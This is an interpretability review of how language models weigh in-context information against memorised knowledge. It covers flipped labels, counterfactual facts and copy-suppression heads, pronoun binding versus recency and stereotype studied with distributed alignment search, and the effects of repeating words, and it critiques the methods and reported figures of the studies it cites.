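Random labels give a model no alternative rule to follow, so they can't show whether it could learn one. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, therefore flipped every label. They still scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% on a two-label task meant the model followed the flipped examples more often than not. Small models stayed near or above 50%, while the much larger text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing.

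Wei and colleagues concluded that only sufficiently large models can override the meaning of labels. Further training to follow instructions made models better at learning labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" but worse at following flipped ones. When labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while the accuracy of its instruction-trained versions fell no lower than chance.

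Later work is less clear about the role of size. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually still learned the labels in the prompt significantly less well when those labels were flipped than when they were correct. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot override label meanings. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which are always different, so it would be zero for any model.

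With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews in one dataset correctly. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label 52.6% of the time, so it followed neither the usual meaning nor the flipped rule consistently. Accuracy on sentiment tasks fell by 5–10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 points after eight.

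Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also found that a model needed many more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that depend mainly on understanding the text in the prompt. Size probably helps, but these results don't support a fixed threshold below which models can't override label meanings. They also don't show how much flipped examples influence current frontier models, which are much larger.

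The answers also don't show how a model follows flipped labels. It could infer that it should give the opposite of the sentiment, or it could copy the label of the most similar review. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations offer some evidence about the related case of meaningless labels. When Llama-3-8B had to classify real text as "Foo" or "Bar", removing 1% of its induction heads lowered accuracy by around 20 percentage points on each of the three tasks that the intact model could do. Removing random heads did considerably less harm, which suggests that heads with an induction pattern become important when the labels give no clue to the answer.

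## A statement that contradicts a known fact

Flipped labels contradict the usual meanings of words, but a prompt can also contradict a fact that the model learned in training, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Both answers are single tokens, so researchers can track each one's logit through the network to look for the components that determine which one the model outputs.

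### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes three steps in recalling a fact, based on experiments that intervened on attention between particular positions. First, early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token. For "iPhone", these might include its maker and the fact that it is a phone. Attention then carries information about the relation, "was developed by", to the final position. Finally, attention heads use that information to extract the matching attribute from the subject. These heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so models store facts in attention heads as well as in feed-forward layers.

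*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found "relation heads", which attend to the relation and promote many possible answers to it, whatever the subject is. These heads help explain why wrong answers of the right kind often rank highly. In the iPhone prompt, a relation head would raise the logits of both "Apple" and "Google", so most of its effect would cancel out in the difference between them.

### Following both answers through GPT-2

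Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built 10,000 prompts like the iPhone example from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. They intended to keep only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small (117 million parameters, 12 layers) ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to see where each answer appeared. In the early layers, the true answer was most visible at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false one was most visible at its own position ("Google"). At the final position, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 in the last. The false answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. To find out why, the researchers calculated each component's direct contribution to the lead:

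contribution = logit added to the false answer − logit added to the true answer

Attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers, and a few heads produced much of the effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favoured the false answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70% of the contributions that favoured the true answer.

Surprisingly, the heads that favored the true answer and those that favored the false one both attended mainly to the false answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced the false answer's lead by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

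They then strengthened the two heads by multiplying each head's attention weight from the final token to the false answer by five. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Removing the heads from GPT-2 therefore lowered the share of true answers by about 3.5 percentage points, while strengthening them raised it by 46. The drop was small partly because GPT-2 gave few true answers to begin with. The gain shows that the heads can control the answer, but not that they have this much influence at their normal strength.

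### Do these heads favour facts or suppress copying?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push GPT-2 toward true answers, but they may not do so by detecting false statements. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it more generally suppresses words that earlier layers predict because they have already appeared. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war".

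The head's weights support this account. For 85% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. On repeated random tokens, the head reduced copying more than any other head in the model. Random tokens contain no factual claims, so the head cannot be suppressing falsehoods there.

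In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations by replacing the false statement with a true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads made correct answers less common, though it should have made little difference if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. With the attention weights multiplied by ten, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B were right less than 70% of the time. When Pythia was wrong, it mostly wrote "the" or "also".

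General disruption probably doesn't explain the result in GPT-2. When the researchers strengthened random heads from the same layers by up to ten times on the original prompts, the model mostly kept copying.

Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-2, describing the heads as "copy regulators" that penalise copying false statements and reward copying true ones. The evidence from weights, random tokens and true statements favours general suppression, at least for head 10.7. But the head may not suppress every answer equally, because its attention to a token depends on how strongly earlier layers predict that token.

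### Where the true answer comes from

If the heads only lower the false answer, something else must supply the true one. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name already contained the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can name the maker of a Honda Aviator by copying "Honda" from the prompt.

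Campregher and colleagues separated the prompts whose subject contains the true answer from the others and multiplied the attention weights in GPT-2 by ten. The model gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject contained it, but only 23% of the time when it did not. In 45% of the prompts without the answer in the subject, the model gave neither the true answer nor the false one stated in the prompt. Much of the apparent shift from copying to memory may therefore have been the model copying the true answer from the subject instead of copying the false one.

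The evidence for recall is better in Pythia-6.9B. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer in the subject, and for the other prompts, strengthening the heads still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Dotsinski and colleagues found another problem with the dataset. Without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so many prompts had no clearly recalled fact to compete with the statement. After they filtered the prompts to fix this, strengthening the two heads still had a large effect in GPT-2. Among answers that matched either the true or the false candidate, the true share rose from 5% to 46%.

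The pattern was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. They switched off the first head and, separately, strengthened the two heads that most favoured the true answer. Neither change had much effect, and true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. About half of each answer's logit appeared only in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

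The important heads also vary with the kind of answer. Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B supported the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. These effects nearly cancelled out across the dataset, so a researcher who ranked heads by their average contribution would have missed this head.

### How familiar the fact is

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied what makes a stored fact hard to override. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others. In one prompt, for example, they stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They also counted how often each country and city appeared in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models.

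Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in the training data. They were also less likely to adopt a false capital when that city was common. For example, they adopted Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This may be because a well-known city is already strongly linked to its own country. As models grew, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, they relied more on memory, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

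Ortu and colleagues also found that models gave the true answer more often when the models were larger and when the true and false answers had similar meanings. In the 10% of prompts with the most similar answers, Pythia-6.9B gave the true one almost 45% of the time. A purely string-based copying process should not depend on this similarity. But similar pairs may be more common in some subjects, such as rival car makers, where the product's name often contains the true answer. The comparison would need to control for that to count as evidence of a semantic effect.

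Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that control the choice. When they multiplied the output of one "memory head" in Pythia-1.4b by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 86% of the time, up from 26%, and the memorised one 4% of the time, down from 43%. The negative multiplier reverses the head's output, so this result doesn't measure how much the head normally contributes. The head mainly promotes geographical words, and the same intervention failed on the broader range of facts in CounterFact.

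Pushing the model toward memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found a similar asymmetry when they added a vector to the residual stream of three models with one to two billion parameters. Making a model copy required a smaller multiple of the vector and worked at more positions in the prompt. Restoring recall required a multiple ten times larger, worked only at the false answer's tokens, and was more likely to disrupt the generated text. Even so, on one set of questions, the best intervention in Gemma2-2B succeeded more often at restoring recall (66% of cases) than at producing copying (34%).

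### Giving familiar words new meanings

A prompt can also contradict what a model knows about a word. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models new definitions for 150 common Mandarin nouns and asked them to translate sentences into English. For example, they defined "码农", which normally means "programmer", as "apple".

The models usually adopted the new meaning, and did so more often for rarer words:

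| Frequency of the Mandarin word | New meaning from another category | New meaning from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Medium | 75.3% | 79.5% |
| Low | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| All words | 75.1% | 79.6% |

The effect of frequency agrees with the results on capitals, since familiar associations seem harder to override. Wu and colleagues estimated frequency from a Chinese text collection, not from the models' training data, so the link to training is indirect. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they found no significant effect of the supplied alternative's frequency.

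The two studies' results also differ on model size. In each of the four model families that Wu and colleagues compared, the larger model adopted the new meaning more often. The prompts may explain the difference, because a definition in a translation task looks like something the model should use, whereas a false statement about Poland comes with no reason to accept it. Larger models may be better both at recalling facts and at recognising what a prompt is for.

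However, the models don't always follow instructions. When the prompt told them to ignore any new definition, they still used it in 60% of translations in the experiment with meanings from another category. Seven of the nine models used it more often than not. Turning on reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's use of the definition under this instruction from 29% to zero. With reasoning on, the two Qwen3 models instead adopted the new meaning almost every time across all the prompts.

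### Prompt against memory, or surface against semantic?

These experiments mainly distinguish answers based on the prompt from answers based on the weights. Either kind of answer can come through the surface-token route or the semantic route. A model that answers "Google" may have copied the string from the prompt, or it may have processed the statement's meaning and answered as if it were true.

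For GPT-2, the evidence points mostly to string copying. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with words such as "Review", "Fact Check" and "Assess". The share of true answers stayed between 2% and 6%, so the model was probably not following an instruction to redefine anything.

Changing the second sentence had a much larger effect. Replacing the repeated wording with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", raised the share of true answers to 50%. The prompt still contained the false statement, but the model no longer had a matching phrase to continue. We would expect this result if token induction heads produced many of the original answers.

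Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on repeated wording because they extract more of the prompt's meaning. The question lowered the false answer's logit by about 20% in GPT-2, but by less than 10% in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, a percentage change in one answer's logit is hard to interpret without the other's. In Pythia, the question was enough to put the true answer ahead on average.

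In Farahani and colleagues' experiments, models tended to copy a false answer from a sentence that addressed the question, and to ignore it in a sentence such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry." The difference could reflect a judgement about relevance, which would require some understanding. But the relevant sentences also repeated the subject's name, so an attention head that matched that name could have found the answer without using the sentence's meaning.

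The translation study gives better evidence that meaning affects the choice. The models adopted the new definition in 86% of translations when it fitted the sentence and in 64% when the familiar meaning fitted better. Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced adoption from 75% to 57%. Repeating the definition up to five times in the same place did not consistently increase adoption. A process that only matched "码农" and copied "apple" should have been less sensitive to the rest of the sentence and to the word "may". But the English word "apple" was in the prompt, so a model could use meaning to decide whether to accept the definition and then copy the string. Many few-shot tasks also allow a model to combine meaning and copying in this way.

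The Python experiments by Abdelsalam and colleagues make copying a less likely explanation. The prompt contains both the code and a misleading name or comment, but the model has to interpret them to get an answer. In one example, the code returns True, while a cue containing the word "odd" implies False, which the model cannot get by copying that word. Across four models of about seven to eight billion parameters, conflicts like this reduced accuracy at predicting the code's output by 39.7 percentage points on average. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading name or comment implied.

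Patching the residual stream at each token revealed three stages:

| Position patched | Layers with most recovery | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | Around 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | Around 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The final token | Around 23–26 | 1.00 |

The high recovery at the two ends is unsurprising, because patching the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the prompt, and patching the final token in a late layer replaces most of the finished prediction. The middle stage is more informative. In the example with "odd", information about the changed word had reached the 0 in the code's test for even numbers, so the effect did not depend only on information passing directly from that word to the final token. The median of 0.52 overstates the effect of a typical token, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only positions with a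 recovery of at least 0.3 and used the best layer for each.

To separate the routes in a conflict with memory, researchers should state the false fact in the prompt without using the answer's tokens. For example, they could tell the model that the capital of Poland is the city where Big Ben stands, and then ask for the capital. A model that answers "London" must have combined the statement with other knowledge. If ablating concept induction heads stopped this answer but ablating token induction heads did not, that would be evidence that the model had adopted the false fact by the semantic route. The Mandarin experiment could use the same approach by giving the new definition in French, as "pomme", so that "apple" never appears in the prompt.

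## Choosing a pronoun: recent word, bound person or stereotype

A prompt that contradicts a known fact gives a model two answers to choose between. Pronouns can give it three. Suppose a text introduces a technician as "they", then mentions that a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept well. It continues, "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." Three simple mechanisms fill the gap differently:

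| Mechanism | What it uses | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | The pronoun that the text gave the technician | they |
| Recency | The latest pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | The pronoun that the model associates with technicians | he |

Only "they" is correct. In June 2026 a team used prompts like this to look for all three mechanisms inside ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They treated recency as token copying, and binding and stereotype as forms of concept copying, following Feucht and colleagues' distinction.

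The prompts came from RUFF, a dataset of more than five million examples by Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, found that a single sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, although people find the task easy. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) found that such sentences also hurt performance in German, whichever pronouns the text used. Among the ten models in the June study, accuracy fell by between 8 and 42 points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-70B, from 90% to 49%, so size alone does not solve the problem.

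### Distributed alignment search, step by step

Replacing a model's whole residual stream at one position would change everything it contains there, including any information about all three pronouns. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find the part that corresponds to one mechanism. It works as follows:

1. The researcher describes the mechanism as a small algorithm with an intermediate value, such as the pronoun bound to the technician. For a base prompt and a source prompt, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer on the base prompt if this value came from the source prompt.
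2. The model runs on both prompts, and the researcher saves the residual stream from the same layer and position in each run.
3. A matrix R rotates both vectors. Rotation changes the axes but loses no information.
4. The researcher replaces some coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, then reverses the rotation.
5. The later layers run as usual, and the researcher compares the model's answer with the algorithm's.

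If D is a matrix that selects the coordinates to replace and I is the identity matrix, the new vector is:

h(new) = Rᵀ [D R h(source) + (I − D) R h(base)]

The rotation matters because a model may not store each piece of information in its own coordinates. In a hypothetical two-number state (a, b), a + b might indicate the latest pronoun and a − b the technician's pronoun. Replacing a alone would change both. Rotating the state by 45 degrees gives each piece of information its own axis.

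Training adjusts R so that the swap produces the algorithm's answer as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The June study used Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to replace. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. The team presented the task as a multiple-choice question with three pronouns, so random guessing would score about a third.

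### Prompts that separate the mechanisms

A swap can distinguish mechanisms only if they predict different answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed prompts for this purpose with lists of people and the things they love. In one example, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The source prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from the source run into the base run. Each possible answer then has a different explanation:

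| Answer | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|
| jam | The position of the person in question (second) |
| ale | The person's name (Ann) |
| pie | A direct pointer to the answer |
| tea | Nothing that changed the answer |

Testing three mechanisms at once would require four possible answers, one for each mechanism and one for no effect. The June study used only three pronouns, "he", "she" and "they", each of which is a single token, so the team built datasets that cover two mechanisms at a time.

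An invented pair of prompts illustrates this for binding and recency. The base prompt uses "he" for both the technician and the customer, while the source prompt uses "they" for the technician and then "she" for the customer. Swapping the bound pronoun should produce "they", and swapping the latest pronoun should produce "she". If the model still answers "he", the swap has had no effect. But "he" is also the stereotypical answer, so this pair cannot test the stereotype.

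For each mechanism, the team found a subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) that could change the model's choice of pronoun. When they tested each subspace on the other mechanisms' data, the binding and stereotype subspaces worked on the same datasets, while the recency subspace worked where those two failed. They concluded that binding and stereotype share a subspace and that recency has its own.

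Some of the successful swaps have a simpler explanation. If the model would answer "they" to the source prompt, a subspace that carries only that answer will pass the test for binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity with "pie" and ran another experiment to rule it out.

### Directions that can change an answer without normally producing it

DAS has a more general limitation, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a network of three hidden units. Given an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is:

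y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input without changing the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping only the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. The swap produces this output without changing the unit that normally produces it, because the difference in the first unit activates the second.

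Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Replacing a feed-forward layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the right name, but replacing one learned direction within it reduced that name's lead over the wrong one by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

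Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They show that by Makelov's own test, the third unit in the small network would also count as illusory. They add that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. These are good objections to the test and to that example, but the arithmetic of the three-unit network still holds, so a successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

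The June study worked with the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer such cases, but Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found a related problem there in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They compared patching a direction learned by DAS with patching the entire state at the same place, which requires no training. In six models of up to one billion parameters, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At the verb in one film review, it produced 86% of the effect of changing the whole input, compared with 9% for patching the entire state.

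Part of the state can have more effect than the whole because the rest may counteract it. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. When they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole-state patch instead, most of the excess disappeared. The June study used cross-entropy, so its learned subspaces may also exaggerate what the models normally do.

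It is less clear how often DAS relies on unused pathways in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted "hidden pathways" in four models. The term comes from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which uses it for parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect the output during an intervention. On a he-or-she task, when the planted pathways were of the more easily detected kinds, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them.

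In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed a similar dependence. The figure was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a different task, matching verbs to their subjects, but only after Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine. DAS clearly can exploit unused pathways, but these results don't show that it usually does.

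A swap can also link two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a model that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and, separately, chooses between "is" and "are". A suitable map could link the two, so that swapping the gender of "the woman next to the counter" changes the verb's number. They found such links in pretrained models, using maps slightly more flexible than a rotation. In the pronoun task, DAS could likewise link a direction that distinguishes occupations to one that controls the pronoun, even if the model never connects them.

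Restricting the map to rotations can reduce these risks, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that more flexible maps reach over 80% intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses another check, counting only the margin by which a learned subspace beats both a random one and a baseline for leaked information. The pronoun study would also benefit from an ablation of the recency subspace. If that subspace normally causes the model to repeat the customer's pronoun, removing it should make the error less common on unmodified prompts.

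### How much each mechanism contributes

DAS shows that three subspaces can each change the pronoun, but not how much the mechanisms contribute when they disagree. To estimate this, the June study fitted a mixture model, an approach that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had used for lists and that builds on *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). Let g, r and s be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. The score for pronoun a is:

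logit(a) = w_G × 1{a = g} + w_R[r] × 1{a = r} + w_S[s] × 1{a = s}

The term 1{a = g} equals 1 if binding predicts pronoun a and 0 otherwise. In the technician example, suppose the weights are 0.5 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1 for stereotype. Converting these scores into probabilities gives about 19% for "they", 51% for "she" and 31% for "he".

The team compared the mixture's probabilities with the language model's, using a similarity score that equals 1 when they are identical. The ten models scored between 0.915 and 0.995. The researchers then refitted the mixture without some of its terms, with these results for five of the models:

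| Model | All three | Without binding | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.889 |

In eight of the ten models, the fit was worst when both recency and stereotype were left out. Leaving out binding made little difference, so the team concluded that the models' pronoun choices depend mainly on recency and stereotype.

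The similarity measure is lenient, so the scores are less impressive than they look. If a model gives "he" 50%, "she" 40% and "they" 10%, and the mixture swaps the first two percentages, the similarity is still 0.99, even though the mixture ranks the wrong pronoun first. A score of 0.915 therefore doesn't mean that the mixture explains 91.5% of the model's answers. Small differences between versions of the mixture are also hard to interpret. Adding a term should never worsen the best possible fit to the same data, yet the mixture fitted OLMo-2-13B better without the binding term.

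The formula also puts binding at a disadvantage, because it gives binding one weight for all three pronouns but gives recency and stereotype a separate weight for each pronoun. Only the recency and stereotype terms can therefore absorb a general preference for "he". Qwen2.5-7B seems to have such a preference. Even with no second person in the text, it was right 90% of the time when the answer was "he", but only 13% when the answer was "they". Giving binding three weights as well would make the comparison fairer.

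Accuracy on ordinary prompts suggests that binding matters more in some models than the mixture implies. With one other person in the text, Qwen2.5-72B was right 78% of the time for "he", 85% for "she" and 84% for "they". Recency would give the wrong pronoun in prompts like the technician example, and a stereotype could not favour all three pronouns equally. The mixture may understate binding because the team fitted it to the model's probabilities after patching the whole residual stream, rather than to its answers on unmodified prompts. For the same reason, a good fit doesn't confirm that the model uses the subspaces from DAS.

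### Removing the copying heads

The June study also searched for attention heads behind the two kinds of copying, in six models of up to 13 billion parameters. It did not reuse the scores that Feucht and colleagues had based on words and random tokens. Instead, the team patched heads between versions of a text that presented the technician and the customer in opposite orders. They ranked heads by how much they raised the technician's pronoun in one test ("concept heads") and the customer's in another ("token heads"). They then set the top heads' outputs to zero at the final token:

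| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

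In most models, a few heads did much of the concept copying. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by no more than 7 points in that test. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose concept heads mattered no more than random ones. Token copying seemed to be spread over many heads, and in OLMo-2-1B some of the drop in accuracy came from removing so many. Removing 72 random heads lowered accuracy by 22 points, compared with 36 for the token heads.

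The most surprising results are the improvements in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after ablation. The researchers' interpretation is that the heads that repeat the latest pronoun compete with the mechanism that selects the right one, so removing them lets the model use the right pronoun. If so, this is an important exception, because ablation is usually expected to make a model worse.

The description of the test makes this interpretation uncertain. In its example, the technician's sentence comes second, so the technician's pronoun is also the latest one. Copying the latest pronoun would give the right answer, and removing the copying mechanism should not help. But the heads' scores track the customer's pronoun. If the accuracy figures also track that pronoun, the improvements are increases in wrong answers. The experiment needs to be repeated with prompts in which the latest pronoun is clearly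 wrong.

The reported figures also contain errors. The study gives Llama's gain as 0.40, but 0.48 and 0.76 differ by 0.28. It gives OLMo-2-7B's loss in the token test as 0.36, but the two accuracies differ by 0.26.

Each accuracy comes from only 50 prompts, so one prompt changes it by two points. Llama answered 14 more prompts correctly, and Qwen 22 more. These are large changes for such a small sample, and removing random heads produced no gains. But the number of heads removed varied from 1 to 72, and a different cut-off could give a different result. The concept test's prompts were also unusually easy. The intact OLMo-2-1B got 94% of them right, compared with 43% on the study's wider set of prompts with a second person.

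These results also don't show that the concept heads work with meaning. The word "technician" appears in both of the relevant sentences, so a head could find the earlier sentence by matching the string and then copy "he" from it. Replacing the second mention with "the person who fixed the machine" would make string matching harder. If removing the concept heads still lowered accuracy with that wording, the case for a semantic route would be stronger.

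### When meaning leads to the wrong pronoun

The semantic route can cause errors too, as stereotypes show. A model that chooses "he" because of what it has learned about technicians is relying on meaning, but it is ignoring what the text says about this technician.

Gender associations can affect a model's answer even when they have nothing to do with the person described. *Guilt by Association* (2026) asked nine models for the likely gender of a person in a short scene. Mentioning something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, although the person did not interact with it. There was no pronoun to copy, so recency cannot explain the shift. Stereotypes can also outweigh explicit information. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports that BERT, an older model, predicted gender correctly in 83% of sentences that matched the stereotype of a profession, but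 in only 44% of those that contradicted it.

The June study defined a model's stereotype for an occupation as the pronoun the model preferred when the text gave no information. For some models, this was just a default pronoun. OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, and OLMo-2-7B preferred "she" for nearly all of them, including engineer and firefighter. A constant preference needs no knowledge of the occupation, so it is weak evidence for the semantic route. Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because it preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers.

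The head ablations tested only pronouns that appeared in the text, so they don't show whether stereotypes and binding use the same heads. The proposed overlap is based on DAS, which has the limitations described above. If stereotypes and binding do share heads, strengthening those heads could make a model more likely to use either the technician's stated pronoun or the stereotypical one. Removing token heads could also lead to stereotypical answers, since a model that stops repeating "she" might answer "he" instead of "they".

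## Repeating a word many times: exact repetition and related meanings

Researchers can run a simpler experiment by changing only the prompt, without finding a subspace or ablating a head inside the model. They repeat a word many times and measure how likely the model is to produce it again. They then replace the copies with words of similar meaning to see how much that probability depended on the exact string.

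### Right after the block or one clause later

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated single-token nouns up to 30 times and measured the probability that the model gave to the same noun at two positions, right after the repeated block and one clause later. In an invented example with three copies, the prompt for the first position is "river river river", and the prompt for the second is "river river river. The word I keep thinking about is".

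Wang tested three models' predictions for the position right after the block. The probability of the repeated word rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies. Token induction heads could produce this result, because each earlier "river" has another "river" after it.

Repetition alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two settings in which Pythia-1.4b repeated identical phrases. In the first, the model fell into a loop by itself after ordinary text. In the second, the prompt already contained the phrase twice. The model was more confident in the early repetitions in the first setting, and some attention heads favoured repetition in only one setting.

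One clause later, Wang tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The word's probability usually rose over the first few copies and then fell. To measure the fall, Wang calculated a drop for each word and averaged it over all the words:

drop = (highest probability − probability at 30 copies) / highest probability

The table shows six of the models. The middle three columns describe the average curve, and the last gives the average drop per word:

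| Model | Copies at the peak | Peak probability | Probability at 30 copies | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 0.187 | 0.132 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.109 | 0.040 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 | 73% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 14% |

This table includes both the largest and smallest drops among the 13 models. The drop has no clear relation to model size, either within the Qwen2.5 series or across the full set. SmolLM2-1.7B had a smaller drop than its 360-million-parameter version (14% against 33%). Wang suggests that the number of layers may matter more, because the smaller SmolLM2 model has 32 layers and the larger one has 24, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

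The average drop was positive in all 13 models, but this is weak evidence because the drop can't be negative. A word's highest probability is always at least as high as its probability at 30 copies. SmolLM2-1.7B has a drop of 14% even though its average curve never turned down. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 turned down before 30 copies, but this result depends on the wording of the new sentence. With each of the four other openings that Wang tried, such as "I want to mention", Qwen2.5-7B's average probability was highest at 30 copies.

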